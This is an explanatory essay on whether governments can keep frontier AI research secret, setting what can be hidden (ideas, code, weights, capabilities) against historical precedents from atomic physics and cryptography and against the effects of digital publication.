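# Can States Keep Frontier AI Research Secret?

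## What would a state have to keep secret?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the research that produces them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. Both governments see them as a source of economic and military strength, so each has a reason to keep its researchers' knowledge from the other. States have tried to keep earlier technologies secret, most notably atomic weapons, with mixed success. Whether they could do so with AI depends a good deal on what they are trying to hide.

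A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of text, images and code through it while a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. A second, usually cheaper round of training teaches the model to follow instructions or work through problems. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can then run the model, a process called inference.

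A government could try to hide five separate things about this work:

- An idea, such as a new way of arranging the function. It may take only a few sentences to state, and nobody can make a rival forget it.
- The code and recipe that turn the idea into a working system: the software, the settings, the mix of training data, the order of the steps.
- The trained weights. They sit in a file, and whoever copies the file has the model.
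- The level of capability reached, meaning what the best system can actually do.
- The existence of the project, along with its staff, buildings, chips and electricity supply.

A developer can reveal one of these and keep another secret. OpenAI sells access to its leading models but keeps their weights secret, so outsiders know roughly how capable the models are without being able to copy them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download. A government might admit to a project and lie about its progress.

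A state would have to keep secret even what its models can do, because just knowing that something works helps a rival. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares this to the four-minute mile, since other laboratories put serious effort into something once one has shown it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

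### Compute, data and algorithms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, data and algorithms as the three inputs to AI progress. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Training datasets have grown about two and a half times a year and now contain trillions of data points. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into ability. For instance, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

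The three inputs pose different problems for a government that wants secrecy. Chips and power stations are physical objects, which guards and customs officers can control. Data takes up a lot of storage and a company can keep it on a few machines, while an algorithm is only information.

In July 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, published the most detailed study of how to protect that information. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as "the novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" AI systems, whether in efficiency, performance or ease of deployment, and sorts them by the stage of a model's life at which they apply.

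Pretraining insights concern how developers design and train the base model. The best known is the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. LSTMs, an earlier type of language model, process a passage one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Post-training insights improve an existing base model, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Further training then pushes the base model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

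Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. One is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them. This is faster than having the large model write each word itself.

This definition of an algorithmic insight excludes weights, raw datasets, and textbook knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights. It includes methods for cleaning and selecting data. An insight can be an idea, the code and recipe behind it, or both.

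### How hard an insight is to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies all six to the transformer, supposing Google had tried to keep it secret, and to an end-to-end training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code.

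| Property | The transformer | A long training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how much a thief has to carry away | A few equations and a diagram | Far more code than anyone could memorise |
| Access: who needs it to do their job | Most people who design, train or serve the model | Many engineers need a part, few need the whole |
| Medium: where it resides | Design documents, code, slides and people's heads | Code repositories, configuration files, internal notes and the habits of the team |
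| Observability: what outsiders can infer from the product | Something: a model's outputs, speed and test scores give hints about its architecture | Very little: a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace |
| Transferability: how well it works elsewhere | High: it works for language, images and protein structures | Lower: engineers tune it to particular chips, data and model sizes |
| Shelf life: how long it stays valuable | Long: leading models still used it eight years later, though nobody knows how soon a rival would have found it | Short in its details, because engineers rework it whenever the hardware changes |

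Here the more valuable item is also the easier one to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation in general between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said that something like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight also tends to exist in several forms. A spy could get a training recipe from code, from a document or from its developers' memories.

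A government has more reason than a company to care about the transferability and shelf life of a secret, because it only needs to keep the secret for as long as it is worth something. The RAND study describes both as "not related to security", which may be right for a company deciding which security measures to buy.

Tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down, also protects the pipeline. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of how to reproduce AI papers automatically, defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that a paper leaves open but a person must make to reproduce its result. Some of these decisions become clear from the code of related projects. Others become clear only when someone runs the program, for example by judging from the training logs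 whether the implementation is correct. Still others are unstated conventions that everyone in the field follows, such as the standard ways of preparing data.

By that definition, a competent outsider can recover tacit knowledge, given enough related code and enough test runs. Keeping it secret therefore only delays a thief, and delays an experienced AI laboratory least. The delay may also be getting shorter. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents language models as a promising way to learn from experts' decisions and put the unwritten know-how behind them into words. The paper covers expertise in general, and how well the method would work for training frontier models is an open question.

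### Stolen weights and stolen insights

A thief can load stolen weights onto suitable chips and run the model immediately, perhaps adapting it with a little extra training, without doing any research. A stolen insight provides no model to run, but it gives the thief the ability to build, and for that reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge some insights more valuable than any single model. Their example is RLHF. A rival that had obtained the technique before its publication could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

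Weights are also easier to protect than insights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its researchers need the insights to do their work. This is why RAND describes so many leak channels and such costly security levels.

Stolen methods are worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and skilled engineers to use them, and such a thief might do better to sell them. According to Epoch AI's essay, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If such a developer learned a competitor's methods on the day a model came out, it would still have to start a new training run of perhaps three months while the competitor moved on. It would also need to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments already take up most of the compute that AI laboratories buy.

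*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how much private methods matter, using the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test called MMLU-Pro. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. Know-how mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others. These figures may understate the role of secrets because the analysis assigns each company one fixed level of skill. If a company invented a technique halfway through the period, the resulting improvement is left unexplained.

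Insights can also be more useful to those who already have more chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They estimated the gap at about 77 times for the larger training runs typical of 2017. A thief with little compute would therefore have gained much less from the transformer than a thief with a lot of it.

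DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as a case where better algorithms helped offset a shortage of hardware, since its models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. That comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. Its widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Good methods helped DeepSeek get much more out of its chips, but did not remove its need for them.

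### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is the most often quoted figure, and it draws on 231 language models. Halving every eight months is an efficiency gain of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about 2.8 times, each year. Researchers multiply this gain by the growth in actual compute to get the growth in "effective compute". Training compute grows fivefold a year, so effective compute grows about fourteenfold.

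That estimate describes the past, and it stops before the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. Later ones mostly come out higher, and they disagree widely:

- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale and found that the training compute for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Depending on which family of models they used for calibration, the answer ran from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.
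- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from early 2026, offers a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the high figure in its title for the cost of matching a capability that someone else has already reached.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates in October 2026, one of them for running models and three for training them. The result works out at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

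The catch-up rate matters most for secrecy because it measures how quickly the compute a follower needs to reproduce the leader's capabilities falls. Even at the old pace of one halving every eight months, matching a given capability takes an eighth as much compute after two years, and at tenfold a year it takes a hundredth. If a state kept its weights perfectly safe, its rivals would still need less and less compute to build an equivalent model, as long as they could find or invent the better methods.

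It is much less clear what those better methods consist of. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a model one at a time and found that, together, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that 88% of the progress up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes: the transformer, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. They extrapolated from very small training runs to ones that used about 100,000 times as much compute, so the exact share is unreliable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum post by a writer who disclaims any expertise, builds on the same experiments to argue that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of method. It suggests that the core learning algorithms, excluding the transformer, have improved by less than ten times since 2018. Epoch AI's essay attributes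 part of the progress to better data, on which leading companies now spend billions of dollars.

The secrets a government would need to guard depend on whether AI progress has come mostly from a few big ideas or from data. If it came from ideas, there are few secrets to keep, but someone could reveal them in a conversation. If it came from data, the secrets are large datasets, which are easier to secure. Rivals could still get some of the data's value through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, because they would only need to be able to use the product.

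## How well was research kept secret when it travelled on paper?

The closest precedents for secret AI research are atomic physics around the Second World War and cryptography in the 1970s. Discoveries then travelled through printed journals, letters and conversations, and a few editors could decide what was published. Comparing the two fields helps to isolate the effect of secrecy, because a country needs uranium or plutonium and the industrial plant to produce it before it can build an atomic bomb, but needs only the mathematics to make a better cipher.

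### How physicists censored themselves

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons, a process called fission. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power an electricity station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs Szilard's campaign to keep the work from Germany. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected he wanted money from his patents.

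After the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard tried again, in New York, to persuade physicists to keep chain-reaction research secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration* (Fleming and Bailyn, 1969), Fermi said this because he considered a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, objected that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

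On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was among the most likely to make the same discovery. He said that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. A letter from Fermi two days later did not mention secrecy, and no cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. By mid-March the teams in Paris and at Columbia had both found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to delay publication, but *Nature* had just printed Joliot's result. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

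Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on 31 March with a more careful plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had come first, but the journals would delay printing while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan could work, so only the French had yet to agree.

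Joliot refused in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American press release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had observed the same neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out. Joliot's refusal ended the plan, although almost every laboratory that mattered had accepted it. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

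The second attempt went better because Europe was at war by then. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, which the editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate (1940), acknowledged on 14 February 1940. The US government still did not want to be involved in censorship. At a meeting that April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they felt necessary.

Two of the results they withheld that spring mattered a great deal. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and carbon turned out to be an excellent one. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure quiet, but the head of his department took Szilard's side. German physicists made the same measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons,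 and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution is justified, because another German physicist soon pointed out that impurities could explain the bad result, and the army judged sufficiently pure graphite too expensive to make.

The other result came from Louis Turner of Princeton, who worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing his paper. The delay protected less than it seemed to, because in July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed almost the same route in a report for the German army. A good physicist could work out the route to plutonium from the published literature, whereas the carbon figure required a difficult measurement, which Germany got wrong.

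A lapse in June 1940 finally led journals to screen papers systematically. Two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's process without noticing its connection to bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors with a voluntary scheme. According to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the American project, editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a small committee of physicists and then told the editors whether to print. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date, which addressed the fear of losing credit that had worried Joliot. The editors kept that promise, and Tate sent the withheld papers off for publication in March 1946, according to archived letters described in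 APS News (2024).

The censorship was hard to hide, however. TIME reported it and noted that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia, a science news site, he concluded that the West was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Moscow already had other clues. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had called for military work on atomic energy, drawing on research published mostly abroad, and Soviet spies had reported on the British project later that year. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that the Americans took the bomb seriously, but not how to build one.

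### The Manhattan Project and its spies

In 1942 the US Army took over the work as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. Groves relied on compartmentalisation, which meant that people learned only what their own job required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. The rule was looser at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists discuss one another's problems and held a weekly colloquium for them.

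The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), finds that Groves wanted to keep the project secret from the Axis powers, from the Soviet Union, and from Congress, the public and most of his own staff. Groves feared that Congress might discover the enormous budget and cut it off. His secrecy failed only against the Soviet Union. He said after the war that his security system had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on disloyalty.

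Compartmentalisation cannot keep a secret from a spy who needs it for his job, as Klaus Fuchs did. Fuchs, a German communist who had taken refuge in Britain, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with a group of British scientists and worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the weapon. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, supplied the design separately, which reassured Moscow that it was not American disinformation. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's workforce, but together they delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material.

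The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that this would have taken two to three years longer without espionage. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), accepts that spying spared Soviet scientists much uncertainty but is less sure that it saved any time, because they laboriously checked and adapted everything they received. Holloway's estimate seems more likely, since checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven.

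### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection secrecy still gave by asking two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb from public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington institute that obtains and publishes declassified records, has collected what the censors have released about it.

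The three could use open literature and unclassified computing support but had to avoid any contact with secret information. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it supports a chain reaction. A uranium gun bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have taken them much less time, but they found implosion more efficient and more interesting. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a small country's government might have cared more about quick results.

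They had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and a final one in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, later told them that it would have exploded with a force on the order of that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Nobody built the bomb the three designed, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the result, although censors have removed most of the experts' reasons. Frank put the three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and they had Livermore's computers for their calculations. More important, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and could read two decades of published work on shock waves, explosives and reactors. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how hard the design would have been in 1943. But it does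 suggest that by the mid-1960s a few able people could reconstruct the design of a basic bomb, however well the government guarded the blueprints. The three saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

### Was it secrecy or plutonium that slowed the bomb?

If three young physicists could design a bomb, something other than the design must have kept most countries from having one. The usual explanation is the difficulty of getting fissile material, and the experiment's own accounts support it. Plutonium production is listed as the major expense in an appendix to the report. To make 50 kilograms, a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium, at a total cost of about $60 million in the prices of the day. Running them would take several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and some $10 million a year.

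The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion. More than four-fifths of that went on the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The Soviet Union had the design of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 but needed four more years to test one, mainly because it had to find uranium and build an industry. Its first production reactor did not start until June 1948.

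Secrecy still had some use, because the plants depended on knowledge as well. The United States and Britain tried to corner the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore, and the Soviet Union had great difficulty separating enough uranium-235 for a gun bomb. Plutonium offered a way round that shortage, but only to a country that could make implosion work, and Fuchs and Hall explained implosion to the Soviets. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from the Netherlands, and they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. In both cases a leak weakened a control on material. Frank also told his audiences that stolen blueprints convey less than people suppose, because understanding how to design a weapon is much harder to transfer.

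The claim that material mattered more than secrecy holds well for the bomb's design but less well for the means of production. By Holloway's estimate, the leaks shortened the US monopoly by two or three years, and the four years it lasted were mostly due to the time construction took. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare advanced chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison fits in that stolen algorithms are also of little use without chips to run them.

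### Ciphers, where no plutonium was needed

Cryptography shows how long research can stay secret when no scarce materials help protect it. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to communicate in cipher first had to share a secret key, and armed forces found it difficult to distribute keys in bulk. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, describes how he solved this problem. He came across a wartime Bell Telephone report on a scheme in which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, which only he can do because only he knows what he added. Ellis realised that two people could do without a shared key if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved in an internal report that this was possible in principle.

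His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and announces only their product, N. The sender turns the message M into the ciphertext C by raising M to the power N and keeping the remainder after division by N:

C = M<sup>N</sup> mod N

The recipient reverses this using P and Q. An eavesdropper would have to work them out from N, which was far too slow for numbers of that size.

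Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public. Both know a base x and a large number q. The first person picks a secret number a and sends x<sup>a</sup> mod q, and the second picks a secret number b and sends x<sup>b</sup> mod q. The first then raises the number he receives to the power a, and the second raises his to the power b, both mod q. Both get x<sup>ab</sup> mod q, which an eavesdropper cannot easily compute.

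Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford knew nothing of this work. In 1976 they proposed the same idea, which came to be known as public-key cryptography, and that November they published the key exchange that Williamson had written up internally three months earlier. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT circulated the RSA cipher, of which Cocks's method is a special case. A declassified history by the US National Security Agency (NSA) puts the secret discovery five years before RSA, but the dates on the GCHQ reports show a gap of less than three and a half years.

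GCHQ kept quiet for another twenty years. The US Department of Defense, in *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, dates its official disclosure to 1997. By then outsiders had built internet security on these methods. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but missed its significance. Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle also invented a different public-key scheme, the knapsack cipher, which turned out to be weak. Ellis says that the closed community never anticipated this scheme. GCHQ made little use of the few years' lead that secrecy gave it.

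### A secret that lasted sixteen years

A method for attacking ciphers stayed secret much longer. In the early 1970s IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for banks and other civilian users that became an American national standard in 1977. The design team knew of a powerful attack but said nothing. Other researchers later discovered and published the attack, which they named differential cryptanalysis. Don Coppersmith, one of the DES designers, revealed the team's earlier knowledge in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

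DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with part of the key and looks up the result in eight fixed tables. It combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, an operation called XOR and written ⊕. Suppose that an attacker can have two messages encrypted, m and m′, and knows how they differ. When the same key k is added to both, the difference stays the same:

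(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

Because the key cancels out, the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing either input. The table produces some output differences more often than others. In one example, a single output difference appears for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. The attacker traces the most likely differences through the rounds, has an enormous number of message pairs encrypted, and looks for pairs whose outputs differ as predicted, which reveal bits of the key.

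IBM's team knew all this by 1974 and chose the tables to resist the attack. No output difference could appear for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each table that the attacker's differences pass through cuts the odds by at least three quarters. The attack therefore needs about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> chosen messages, too many to be practical. IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, the company feared that publishing them would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage.

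Outsiders began to get close to differential cryptanalysis in 1988. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the technique in 1990, just before Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* set it out in general form. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

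The table shows how long each holder kept its secret before the first important rival or the public learned it, whichever happened first. For the carbon result, the rival is Germany.

| Secret | Holder | Years held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Physicists at Columbia | About two weeks, March 1939 | Joliot's team published the same finding |
| Carbon makes a good moderator | Physicists at Columbia, then the US government | About 5, 1940–45 | The US government described its reactors after the war |
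| Design of the plutonium bomb | Manhattan Project | Less than 1, 1945 | Fuchs and Hall gave it to the Soviet Union |
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ | About 6, 1970–76 | Diffie and Hellman had the same idea |
| A cipher of the RSA type | GCHQ | About 3½, 1973–77 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found it again |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | About 16, 1974–90 | Academic cryptographers found it again |

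None of the three cryptographic secrets leaked, but outsiders rediscovered them all, and did so much sooner when they had a reason to look. Businesses needed a way to exchange keys over computer networks, whereas hardly anyone outside government was breaking ciphers for a living in 1975. The IBM team had also made DES resistant to its attack, which removed the easiest reward for finding it.

These durations probably understate how long secrets can last. Ellis writes that professional cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once they can gain nothing more from it, so historians cannot count the secrets that are still being kept. But three of the six secrets in the table lasted less than four years, and spies or independent discovery ended all of them except the carbon result.

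### The NSA's quarrel with the universities

Academics were now discovering what the agencies already knew, and the NSA looked for ways to stop them but had few. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, paid for much of the research, and in April 1977 it refused to give the NSA any control over its grants. The NSA had reviewed Rivest's grant application, but the wording was so general that its staff did not see the threat. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* quotes an internal history on the Diffie–Hellman method: "NSA regarded the technique as classified. Now it was out in the open." The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material.

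In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that many of the papers would need government approval under arms export rules. The BBC's *Geeks v government* attributes the letter to a government agency, but the NSA's history says Meyer acted on his own. Because of the letter, Hellman's students at Stanford did not present their work. The university's lawyer thought he could defend the researchers under the First Amendment, but the university could pay legal costs only for professors.

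Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's director almost on the day Meyer sent the letter, first tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, and violations would have been punishable by prison. Congress never seriously considered it. Some of his staff had advised doing nothing, because a public argument might prompt other countries to buy better ciphers.

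Inman then went to Berkeley to talk to hostile academics, which led to a voluntary scheme much like Breit's. Researchers could submit papers to a five-member board, on which the NSA held a minority of seats. Hellman voted for the scheme. The board asked for very few changes, and the NSA once helped Shamir get a secrecy order on a patent application lifted. The scheme eased the dispute but could not restore the government's monopoly. Breit had the support of nearly every American author and editor in wartime, whereas Inman was asking for cooperation in peacetime, after the main ideas had already been published.

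### A program printed as a book

The export rules were still in force in 1991, when Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) so that ordinary people could encrypt their email with public-key methods. Copies of the program soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for exporting munitions without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

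US export rules treated encryption software as a weapon but did not restrict printed books. In 1995 MIT Press therefore published the complete source code of PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, as a book that anyone could legally mail to another country. Zimmermann's company printed the code for a later version in a form that scanners could read easily. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and in 1997 released a working program from code that had left the United States entirely on paper.

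## What did digital distribution and open publication change?

The encryption program PGP could leave the United States legally only as a printed book. Almost everything an AI laboratory produces, including its papers, code and weights, is a file from the start. Files are far easier to copy than paper, but their owner can also lock them on a server and record who opens them. The table compares research in the digital era with paper research from about 1939 to 1975.

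| Factor | Paper | Digital files | Effect on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A typist, a camera or a press, taking hours to weeks | Almost free, and every copy is perfect | Hurts |
| Sending abroad | Days or weeks by post or courier | Seconds to hours | Hurts |
| Number of copies | A few for a secret report, perhaps thousands for a journal | No limit, and nobody can count them | Hurts once a file is out |
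| Recall | An editor can stop an issue at the printer, and an owner can collect numbered copies | A publisher can delete only its own copy | Hurts |
| Search | Library indexes that people read by hand | Full-text search, and AI models that summarise papers | Hurts |
| Theft | A thief needs someone inside the building | An intruder can copy files from another country | Hurts |
| People abroad who can use it | A small number of specialists | Many thousands of researchers, few of whom have frontier-scale compute | Hurts, though less at the frontier |
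| Record of readers | A sign-out sheet | An automatic log of who opened or copied what | Helps |
| Use without a copy | Rare, since whoever reads a report has its contents | Customers can use a model without receiving its weights | Helps |

### How long a leak takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or one terabyte. There are eight bits in a byte, so an internet connection that carries one gigabit (10<sup>9</sup> bits) per second sends the whole model in

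8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per weight it takes twice as long, while a ten-gigabit connection cuts the original time to 13 minutes. For comparison, Soviet spies spent years getting some 10,000 pages out of the Manhattan Project. If each page held 3,000 characters, the text would come to 30 megabytes, which the one-gigabit connection could send in a quarter of a second.

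Whoever receives the trillion-weight model also needs the hardware to run it. Just holding it in memory takes at least thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A company or a government can buy those easily, but most individuals cannot.

A key idea can be far smaller. The central operation of the transformer, called attention, fits on one line:

Attention = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup> / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from a passage of text. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for how relevant each word is to every other word. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries per word in Q and K, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, which the model uses to mix the information in V. A researcher could memorise this one-line formula and write it down in another country the next day.

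Small ideas were already this portable in 1939, when the number of neutrons per fission would have fitted in a telegram. Digital technology made a much bigger difference to large secrets. At 3,000 characters a page, a terabyte of text would fill more than 300 million pages, far too many for anyone to smuggle out on paper.

### How AI research became public

Physicists had long mailed each other copies of their articles before publication. In 1991 Paul Ginsparg moved this exchange online with a server at Los Alamos. It grew into arXiv, where most AI researchers now post preprints (papers released before or without peer review). In 2001 forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned to support a free online competitor. Companies also shared their work openly. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in 2015 and the weights of its language model BERT in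 2018.

Digital distribution and open publication let researchers publish without going through the editors on whom wartime secrecy had relied. Gregory Breit could screen American nuclear physics in 1940 because nearly all of it passed through a few journals. An AI researcher can now post a preprint after only a light check by moderators and upload the code without any check.

Sharing code has become normal as well. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The yearly number of papers rose from 1,206 to 12,026. Among papers that reported experiments, the share offering open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with neither open code nor open data fell from 29% to 4%. Papers counted as offering open code if they mentioned a link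 to it, so some of the links may lead to incomplete or broken programs.

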